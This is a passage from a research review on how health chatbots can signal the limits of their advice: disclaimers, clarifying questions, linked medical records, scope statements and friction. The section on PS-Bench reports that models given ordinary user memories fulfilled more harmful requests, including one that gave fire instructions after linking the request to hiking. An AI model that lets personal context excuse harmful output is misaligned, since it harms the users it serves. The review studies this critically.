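The most recent count of disclaimers found for this report comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*. They tested ten models in November 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and counted advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in only 28% of answers about five cases with medical images.

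Disclaimer rates can differ widely even when studies count only explicit statements. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, while Sharma and colleagues had found them in at most 11.7% of its answers about mammograms. As of late 2026, many text answers probably still recommend seeing a doctor, but no published count seems to show how often the newest models include an explicit disclaimer.

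### A test of three interventions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 US adults for two tasks. One task was to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The other was to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

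Participants first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice, and paid a small bonus for correct answers. They assigned each participant at random to one of four versions of the advice:

- **Control.** The advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and "adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context.
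- **Highlighted uncertainty.** Red or pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which people followed advice that did not improve their answer, and justified reliance is the share in which they followed advice that did. In the table, people count as following the advice on the jars if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

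| Version | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: justified reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: justified reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 53% | 74% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 38% | 52% | 58% | 80% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 58% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but they also seemed to reduce justified reliance, though not significantly. The disclaimer had a borderline effect on over-reliance, but it was the only intervention that did not also seem to discourage people from following good advice. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told good advice from bad by dividing justified reliance by over-reliance, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only significant improvement in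 either task.

The disclaimer helped less with the jar estimates, making no significant difference by the halfway measure. When the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the disclaimer reduced over-reliance from 32% to 21%, but justified reliance also seemed to fall, from 47% to 39%. By the same measure, highlighting significantly reduced justified reliance, to 30%.

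Implicit answers, which left people to finish the calculation themselves, did the most to stop them following bad advice about the jars. But many people also ignored good advice, and some may have thought the calculation was not worth the effort. When any movement towards the advice counted as following it, reliance on good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is promising but may be due to chance. The researchers compared three interventions with the control group on two tasks. Even if none of the interventions worked, about one such study in five would produce at least one result as strong as the disclaimer's. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve participants' final scores.

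The disclaimer did affect confidence in a useful way. Across all the logic answers, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group's confidence rose significantly less when the advice was bad than when it was good.

The experiment made careful thinking easier than it usually is. Participants had already worked out their own answer, so a disclaimer could encourage them to keep it. Someone who asks a chatbot about fasting may not have an answer of their own. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that appears on every answer.

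This disclaimer is more relevant to the problem of fit than "ChatGPT can make mistakes". But the experiment could not test whether it helps users adapt advice to their own circumstances, because each logic question and each jar of beans had the same correct answer for every participant. The reminder also leaves users to work out which of their circumstances matter, whereas a scope statement would name them.

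### Doubting, checking and changing course

People who ignore a disclaimer may have failed at any of several steps, and most experiments cannot show which. A June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separates four steps: doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and letting the result affect the decision. All 18 studies in its main table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Progress at one step may not lead to progress at the next. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people visited more websites but did not become more accurate.

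Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims it had made.

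More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. In another experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone, which can make an answer seem complete without making it easier to check, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

The review covers false information, so none of this shows that people can learn to spot advice that is true but unsuitable for them. Users who are warned that a chatbot often gives wrong dates know to check the dates. A similar warning for unsuitable advice would be that the chatbot often overlooks the medicines people take, which would at least prompt someone on insulin to think about their insulin.

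Some evidence suggests that even general warnings help. Reis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with voice assistants, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A spoken warning is harder to overlook than small print, so the disclaimer may have helped mainly because people noticed it. Bickmore and colleagues point out that targeted warnings would need the assistant to recognise unsafe questions, which is difficult when the danger depends on who is asking.

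Placing a written disclaimer more visibly might also help people notice it, but there is little evidence either way. Todkar showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain type, at the end in bold, or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is suspect, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw one in bold.

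Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can raise trust by making an AI seem honest about its limits. That is possible, but it is based on a few open comments, not a comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer. The passages about AI also gave general information about AI systems rather than a chatbot's answer to a personal question.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that a company that markets its chatbot as reliable can suppress the doubt its own disclaimer is meant to raise. They cite DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after US regulators objected that it had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

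### What the law requires

Most legally required chatbot warnings tell users that they are dealing with a machine. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a package of delays to other parts of the Act left it largely unchanged, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

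Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, reports that fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

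US rules on chatbot disclaimers differ between states. New York requires companion chatbots, which simulate social relationships, to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The New York State Senate says the reminder is due at least once a day and during chats longer than three hours, but according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, it is due at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

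California has had disclosure and safety rules for companion chatbots since January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Utah and Colorado regulate chatbots more generally, as JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does little to help people judge whether its advice fits their situation. The person on insulin probably knew they were talking to a machine before they asked about fasting.

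New York came close to requiring a warning about accuracy as well. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have made companies clearly display a notice that a generative AI system's outputs "may be inaccurate", with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who did not receive it. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026.

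Campbell reports that Hochul objected that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might violate free-speech protections, because it covered artistic work as well as factual answers. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Clyde Vanel, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

Even if the bill had become law, a company could have displayed the notice and still given every user the same fasting plan, whether or not it suited them. None of these laws, as the sources describe them, requires a chatbot to tell users that accurate advice may be wrong for them, or to say whom it does not suit.

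Companies may still have a legal reason to do more than display a notice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that telling users a chatbot may make mistakes gives organisations only limited protection. But those cases involved false information. If a chatbot's advice was accurate and the customer had not mentioned the fact that made it unsuitable, it would be harder to argue that the company was to blame.

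## Does it help if the chatbot knows the user's circumstances?

A disclaimer leaves users to work out whether general advice applies to them. A chatbot could instead fit its advice to each user if it had the relevant facts, which it could ask for or find in past conversations and medical records. In tests, answers improve when the model has these facts, but users often leave them out, and chatbots given the facts sometimes ignore them or become less careful.

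### Where the information went missing

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used a chatbot to help with medical scenarios did no better than a control group using other sources. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

The gap was much wider for naming at least one relevant condition. The table shows how often one came up at each stage.

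| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between user and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The fall from the first row to the second suggests that important facts never reached the model. The fall from the second row to the third happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, which at least half of those users left out of their answer. A chatbot that knew the user's circumstances would mainly prevent the first fall. It might also reduce the second by making fewer wrong suggestions. On average, the chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were correct. The users' final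 lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

To look for causes, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

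These participants had the facts written in front of them, so forgetfulness and embarrassment can't explain why they left some out. Real patients would have to remember the facts, but they might also try harder because the illness would be their own.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but do not know whether people using them would do better too. When they repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario did not match those of real people. Many tests of clarifying questions also use simulated patients, which is a reason for caution about their results.

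### Choosing a question

A clarifying question is useful only if the answer could change the advice. To choose one, a chatbot could list the facts it does not know and consider what it would advise for each possible answer. If the advice would be the same every time, it can skip the question. Otherwise, the value of asking is

V = L₀ − Σ p(x)L(x).

L₀ is the average harm if everyone receives the single piece of advice that does the least harm overall. For each possible answer x, p(x) is the share of people who would give it, and L(x) is the average harm that remains after the chatbot adjusts its advice to that answer. The question is worth asking if V is greater than the burden of asking it.

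In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which one question about medicines reverses the recommendation. A patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. For most adults, the right advice is to rest, sip fluids and get help if it gets worse. But this patient injects insulin and has skipped a dose, so the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis. The right advice is then to seek urgent care unless someone can rule that out, because sleeping it off could be fatal.

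Suppose that 2% of the people who send such a message inject insulin and, for simplicity, that all of them and no one else need urgent care. Suppose also that answering a question causes 1 unit of harm, a needless trip to urgent care causes 100, and staying at home when urgent care is needed causes 2,000. Telling everyone to stay at home would cause an average of 40 units of harm (2% of 2,000), and sending everyone to urgent care would cause 98 (98% of 100), so staying at home is the better general answer. If the chatbot asks "Do you take any regular medicines, such as insulin?" and everyone answers truthfully, it can give each group the right advice. The question would prevent an average of 40 units of harm and cause 1. Asking which restaurant the food came from would also cause 1 unit, but would prevent none if the advice stayed the same.

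Everyone has to answer the question, although it changes the advice for only one person in 50. Each further question adds to this burden, and people may lose patience and leave before they get any advice. If a fact mattered for only one person in 10,000, and the harm was as serious, asking about it would save just 0.2 units and would not be worthwhile. One question can also miss some exceptions, such as the person in the fasting example who has recovered from an eating disorder.

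### Advice first, questions later

Chatbots often ask good questions too late. Hua and colleagues wrote four medical cases that began with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and revealed the danger over later messages. In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model went through each case once with no added instructions and once with a short one to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

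| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Advised care at home before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With the instruction, all three models asked questions before advising, but two still didn't ask the one that mattered most for the vomiting patient. The models were most careful with the patient who wrote "chest hurt", which sounds dangerous from the start. Four cases with one run of each are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such mistakes.

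Giving advice first is sometimes reasonable, because it saves time for the many people the advice suits. Hua and colleagues also sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT itself, which was then running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply began with home care, then told anyone with "significant underlying medical conditions" to seek urgent care, and ended by asking about medical conditions. A person on insulin who read the whole reply would have had two reminders to consider their condition. The researchers worry that someone who feels very ill may stop reading before reaching either one.

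Models may ask for details even less often when the question comes with a photograph. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios with an image, a question and a hidden fact that made ordinary advice risky. For example, someone with a nut allergy might ask about a picture of baklava. The models answered directly 86–99% of the time instead of asking for more information. The models' safety ratings rose substantially when the researchers supplied the user's profile, though these ratings also covered empathy and tailoring, as in the test by Wu and colleagues.

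The same researchers built a separate program that reads the image and the user's question and predicts whether the chatbot should ask for more information before answering. Given one input that called for more information and one that did not, it would correctly tell which was which about 98% of the time. Such a program can recognise the kinds of question for which a hidden fact, such as a nut allergy, often matters, but it cannot tell which users have the allergy. Recognising those questions may be enough to decide when to ask.

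### Measuring whether chatbots seek context

HealthBench, a test published by OpenAI in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure this skill. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the criteria for marking the replies. One of its themes is context-seeking, which means noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most informative details.

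Recent reports usually give only an overall score, which combines asking for context with skills such as accuracy and clear writing, so a model could improve its score without asking better questions. For example, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 32.0 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. On HealthBench Professional, which tests an assistant for clinicians, they scored 59.1 and 57.8.

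These scores include a correction for length, because long replies can meet more of the doctors' criteria. For HealthBench Hard, the corrected score is

s′ = s − 0.0000784(n − 2,000),

where s is the original score from 0 to 1 and n is the number of characters in the reply. A reply of 4,000 characters loses almost 16 points out of 100, while a clarifying question of 200 characters gains about 14. Without the correction, a developer trying to raise a model's score would have more reason to make it cover every possibility than to make it ask one short question.

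Newer models do not always score higher. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses only the mental health conversations, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.620. These are also overall scores, so they do not show whether the newer model asked fewer questions.

OpenAI has reported progress in getting models to ask for context, but without figures. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company asked doctors to write replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access. A separate group of doctors then compared these with replies from several models. GPT-5.5 Instant left out needed requests for context less often than older models or the doctors who wrote replies did. Doctors may ask fewer questions when writing a single reply than when a patient is in front of them. The result is also compatible with Hua and colleagues'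 observation that the same model asked the vomiting patient for context only after giving advice.

At least one trial has involved people asking about their own health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes four studies with a total of 163 participants. People valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then built a chatbot that sought context and compared it with an ordinary one in a randomised trial, without telling participants which was which. Participants rated the context-seeking chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns.

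This suggests that a few questions annoy users less than developers might fear, at least users who have agreed to take part in a study. But the ratings reflect what people thought of the advice, and people often cannot tell whether advice fits them. In a trial, doctors could check the fit by reviewing each participant's medical records and judging whether the advice was safe for that person.

### What memory and linked records can supply

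A chatbot does not need to ask for the decisive fact if it already has it. Many chatbots can now remember details from earlier conversations, and some can read medical records. In January 2026, OpenAI began letting a limited group of users link their medical records to ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT. More than 70% of those users' health conversations happened outside it, so in July the company let ChatGPT use linked records in any conversation and opened the feature to US adults, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

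Users can give ChatGPT access to their medicines, test results, recent appointments, sleep and exercise by linking records from US hospital systems and data from Apple Health. This could help the person who asks about fasting and does not think to mention that they take insulin, because the insulin would be in their records. It could also have helped in some of the donated ChatGPT conversations, where advice looked safe until a judge saw what the user had disclosed weeks earlier.

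Records can also be wrong or incomplete. A medicine may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it, so OpenAI asks users to correct their information and check important details against the original source. An eating disorder that never led to treatment would not appear. Records also contain little about what a person wants, such as whether they are trying to lose weight quickly or would rather keep eating with their family.

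The chatbot also has to recognise when a user's medical record is relevant. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* tells users to add "@Health" to a message if ChatGPT doesn't use their linked data when they expect it to. But someone who has forgotten that insulin affects fasting has no reason to expect ChatGPT to use their medical records, or to notice that it hasn't.

Permission settings create a similar problem. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before using linked data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for add-ons, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". If this default lets ChatGPT read records without asking each time, ChatGPT may catch more dangers that users have overlooked, but users have less control over when it does so.

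### When personal facts do not make answers safer

Even with the right facts, a chatbot can make an answer sound more personal without making it safer. It might greet someone on insulin by name, mention their early shifts and still recommend the usual fasting plan. It is unclear whether chatbots adjust their tone more readily than their safety advice. But adding a few personal facts to a question raised safety scores only slightly in tests by Kempermann and colleagues, and most of the models tested by In and colleagues answered risky requests even when given the user's profile. In and colleagues suspect that models struggle to identify what is dangerous for the user while also writing a helpful reply, which would explain why some did better when they first listed what to avoid.

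Personal facts can also make a chatbot less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) introduced PS-Bench, a test of how memory affects a model's response to harmful requests. The researchers gave five models the same requests with and without memories of a user's ordinary life, such as hobbies, work and plans. In one example, a chatbot without memories refused a dangerous request about fire. Given a memory that the user liked hiking, it treated the request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

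The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. The range in the last column covers five different memory systems.

| Model | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

PS-Bench shows that a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a true fact about the user, although it does not measure misfit, because its requests are harmful whoever makes them. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Such facts should make a chatbot more careful. But if a user has often talked about being short of money, for instance, a risky way of making money quickly may seem reasonable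 to help with, even though that user can least afford to lose money. In a harder version of the test, harmful answers rose most for an invented user who had lost several people close to her and relied heavily on the chatbot for emotional support.

Reminding the chatbot not to let personal information excuse an unsafe request reversed much of the increase in harmful answers that came with memories. In tests of GPT-4o mini with three memory systems, the reminder reduced harmful answers by an average of 27%. With two of the systems, the model then gave harmful answers less often than it did without memories. With the third, the reminder also made the model noticeably worse at answering questions about past conversations.

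The models in PS-Bench are no longer current, and some of the users' histories were synthetic. The researchers also judged single replies, so they did not test whether a chatbot would notice the danger later in a conversation.

### Privacy

Linking medical records also exposes them to new risks. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, says people lose that protection for records they share with ChatGPT. In January 2026 she warned that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*).

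At the July launch, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations that drew on linked records, whatever the user's settings. That November, it updated its *Health Privacy Notice* to say that it may use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It still does not train on the linked records themselves. Personal accounts allow training on conversations unless the user turns that setting off, according to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*.

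Users can unlink their records, and OpenAI then deletes the linked data within 30 days. But any details from the records that ChatGPT has already included in a conversation remain until the user deletes that conversation.

These risks also limit how well personalisation works, because some users are already reluctant to share health information with a chatbot. People with stigmatised conditions, such as addiction or an eating disorder, may be especially reluctant to link their records, although general advice can be particularly dangerous for them. Answering a clarifying question requires less disclosure, since a person can name one medicine without sharing a whole medical history. But the answer still becomes part of the conversation, and the chatbot may save it to its memory.

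### Trust in personalised answers

Users may also trust a personalised answer more than they should. If they know the chatbot has read their records, they could reasonably assume that it has checked for dangers, and stop looking for them.

The evidence described so far is indirect and mixed. Some of Kopka and colleagues' interviewees trusted a system more when its advice seemed personal, but participants in Landrum and colleagues' experiment doubted advice that used a patient's details to reach a surprising conclusion. Personalisation may therefore raise trust most when the advice matches what people already expected, which is also when a missed exception is hardest to notice.

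More trust could cancel out the benefit of better information. Suppose a general fasting plan is wrong for 14% of the people who ask, as in the earlier example, and 30% of them follow it. Then 4.2% of everyone who asks acts on advice that is wrong for them. Now suppose linked records reduce the share who get the wrong advice to 8%. If 30% of them still follow it, the figure falls to 2.4%. But if 60% follow it because it seems written for them, the figure rises to 4.8%. The 8% would mostly be people whose records lack the fact that makes the plan wrong for them, and they would be falsely reassured because the chatbot seemed to know them.

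Researchers could measure this effect by giving everyone the same savings advice and telling a random half that the chatbot had based it on their financial records. If being told this made people more likely to follow advice that did not suit them, the chatbot would need to show which facts it had used and which it lacked.

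## Can the answer or the screen show where advice stops applying?

A chatbot that has not been told whether someone takes insulin can still tell them that its advice depends on it. Several designs try to make such limits easier to see, while leaving users to judge whether the advice fits them. Most experiments on these designs used answers that were right or wrong for everyone. The best evidence on how people judge whether advice fits them comes from drug packaging, because people who buy medicine without a prescription have to work out for themselves whether it is safe to take.

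### Naming the people the advice does not suit

A hedged version of the fasting answer might read:

"Intermittent fasting might help some people lose weight, but it may not be right for everyone."

A version with a scope statement, a line that says to whom the advice does and does not apply, might read:

"If you take insulin or tablets that lower blood sugar, speak to your prescriber before you skip any meals. Do not follow this plan if you are pregnant or have had an eating disorder. For most other healthy adults, eating only within an eight-hour window is a reasonable way to lose weight."

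The hedge makes every reader a little less sure, including those the plan suits. The scope statement gives the person on insulin a reason to stop and a next step, even if they didn't know that skipping meals was dangerous. The scope statement comes first because a warning after detailed instructions may come too late, as Kempermann and colleagues argued about the weight-loss answer.

No published experiment seems to have compared these two kinds of chatbot answer. But *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews nearly 20 years of research on the standard label that US law requires on non-prescription drugs. In these studies, people were much better at understanding the label than at using it to decide whether the drug was right for them. About 90% understood individual warnings, such as those about pregnancy and liver disease, on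 a proposed label for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. In another study, only three of the 209 people who believed they could start taking lovastatin immediately were correct on all the label's criteria.

Small error rates add up when a label has many criteria. If people had a 90% chance of getting each of six criteria right, and their errors were unrelated, only 53% would get all six right, which is still far more than three in 209. Lovastatin buyers also had to know their cholesterol level and their risk factors for heart disease, which many people do not. The fasting answer is easier to apply, since someone who injects insulin knows it and needs to act on only one line. Every slip also counts as a failure in the lovastatin result, though Catlin and Brass note that most small departures from a label do no harm.

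People also make mistakes with more familiar drugs. In a study of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, 19% of participants did not meet all six criteria on the label. In a study of another group of drugs that reduce stomach acid, 54% of buyers did not meet the criteria. In one survey, only 42% of people said they read the whole label when taking a non-prescription drug for the first time. A scope statement at the top of a chatbot's reply should be harder to miss than small print on a box.

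The label research also gives some support for specific warnings. People's intentions were more accurate when a label for the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) clearly described liver damage, how serious an overdose is and what to do about one. In a test of several warnings about taking acetaminophen with alcohol, people best remembered an explicit one in red that explained the hazard. But Catlin and Brass warn that highlighting one danger may draw attention away from others, so a chatbot should not list every possible exception. Unlike a printed label, it can choose the few that matter most for the question. To choose them, it could list the groups a plan might harm before writing the plan. A similar step helped some models in the tests by In and colleagues, which did better after listing what to avoid telling a particular user.

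### Matching the warning to the person

A program can also compare the warnings with the user's circumstances. *Personalized labeling* (Liu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea for a phone app that would check a drug's warnings against a person's health history and medicines. The app would show a green tick or a red stop sign over a package when the person pointed the phone at it.

In the experiment, 72 people looked at drug labels on a computer and judged whether each drug was appropriate for a particular patient. The researchers told half of them how the app would work. In that group, accuracy rose from 93.3% with the standard label to 97.7% with the tick or stop sign, and the average time for a correct decision fell from 19.1 to 9.6 seconds. The other half were no more accurate with the symbols than without them, so people may ignore a symbol if they do not know what it is based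 on.

Participants were right more than nine times in ten even with the standard label, far more often than the people choosing lovastatin for themselves. The tasks differed in many ways, but it may matter for chatbots that Liu and colleagues gave participants a description of the patient, so nobody had to remember a relevant illness or medicine. Readers may find it easier to apply a warning to a stranger whose facts are in front of them than to themselves.

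A questionnaire can bring those facts to mind. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes a trial in which 1,196 people used a web app to find out whether they could take a low dose of rosuvastatin, another cholesterol drug, without a prescription. They entered their cholesterol values, blood pressure, other medicines and personal details, and the app displayed "Do Not Use", "Ask a Doctor" or "Ok to Use". The app's result matched a clinician's in 90.7% of cases.

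The trial tested fit with real people and a real drug, but its result can't be compared directly with the lovastatin result, because the lovastatin study required people to be right about every criterion, while the trial compared only the final verdicts. The trial also focused on people who were likely to be suitable for the drug, according to Cleveland Clinic, an academic medical centre, so it was a weak test of whether the app could turn away unsuitable people. Cleveland Clinic also reports that in an earlier study of the same approach, published in 2021, the app denied access to a high percentage of ineligible people.

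US drug regulators have since allowed companies to seek approval to sell some drugs without a prescription if buyers first complete an extra step, because for those drugs "labeling alone cannot adequately communicate" what people need to know (Federal Register, 2024). The step could be a questionnaire, according to FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*. The agency had not approved any such drug when it published that explanation.

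A chatbot could use a much shorter version. Before showing a fasting plan, it could display a checklist with boxes for insulin, other diabetes medicines, pregnancy, a past eating disorder and "none of these". Unlike a general question about medicines, the checklist would show people which facts matter, so they could judge whether the plan suits them without disclosing anything. It may also help users like those in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), who expected a health chatbot to offer templates showing what to disclose and when, and were unsure whether to begin with a few symptoms or their whole medical history.

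The checklist would take only seconds, and participants in *Towards Better Health Conversations* accepted longer delays when a chatbot asked them for context. But people might tick "none of these" without reading, and anyone whose condition was missing from the list could conclude that the plan was safe for them.

### Narrowing the claim

A chatbot could also reword the claim itself. An invented example is "In a 12-week trial, 7 of 10 adults who ate only within an eight-hour window lost weight." This wording attributes the claim to a study, puts it in the past tense and gives a number. People rate past-tense findings as applying less widely, and the number should stop them from assuming that fasting works for nearly everyone.

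None of this would warn someone on insulin. Adding "The trial excluded people who take insulin" would do more, because readers can recognise themselves in that group. Attributing a claim to a study therefore helps readers judge whether the advice applies to them mainly when the answer also says who took part.

Giving an average risk can even hide the danger to some readers. Suppose an answer correctly says that fasting is unsafe for 1 in 20 adults. Readers may each think their own risk is 5%, when it is close to zero for most of them and much higher for someone on insulin.

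The closest test of such wording with a chatbot concerned accuracy. Degachi and colleagues wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health. The "scientific" version cited experts, studies and statistics, while the friendly one used humour and emojis. Both contained an error in one of three replies. The 57 participants did not differ significantly between versions in how often they agreed with the chatbot or answered correctly. The experiment was small and changed several features of style at once, so it can't show whether attribution or numbers would help on their own.

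### Making people think before they accept an answer

In design, friction is an obstacle added deliberately to slow people down. One kind, called cognitive forcing, makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice, for example by having them commit to a first judgement. The method came from medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forms of cognitive forcing with two kinds of simple explanation and with no AI help in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

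A good reason to ask people for a judgement before they see any advice is that advice can make them less willing to admit they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people chose not to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice still chose not to answer only 7% of the time. Someone who would have said "I don't know whether fasting is safe for me" may stop questioning its safety once they see a fasting plan.

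Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), making people write their own response before seeing the AI's did not offset the harm from false AI answers. People also relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first, perhaps because they wanted a rest from the extra effort. A chatbot that required extra effort only occasionally could therefore make people less careful the rest of the time.

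Whether it helps to think before consulting a chatbot also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who worked alone before using a language model tended to write better essays if they had enough time, but worse ones if they were rushed. A chatbot should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance without first asking them to write down their own opinion.

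Two recent experiments added friction to writing tasks done with language models. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people tried six designs. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another made people draft their own response before the chatbot replied. All six raised workload and took longer than an ordinary chatbot, and on average they also took longer than writing without AI. The 20-word minimum added 3.4 minutes to a task that took 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot.

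Some participants reached the minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters or pasting in the chatbot's earlier text. An honest user could also reach it without giving the fact that matters most. For example, "I want to lose some weight before my sister's wedding in June, so is intermittent fasting a good way to do it?" has 22 words but does not mention insulin.

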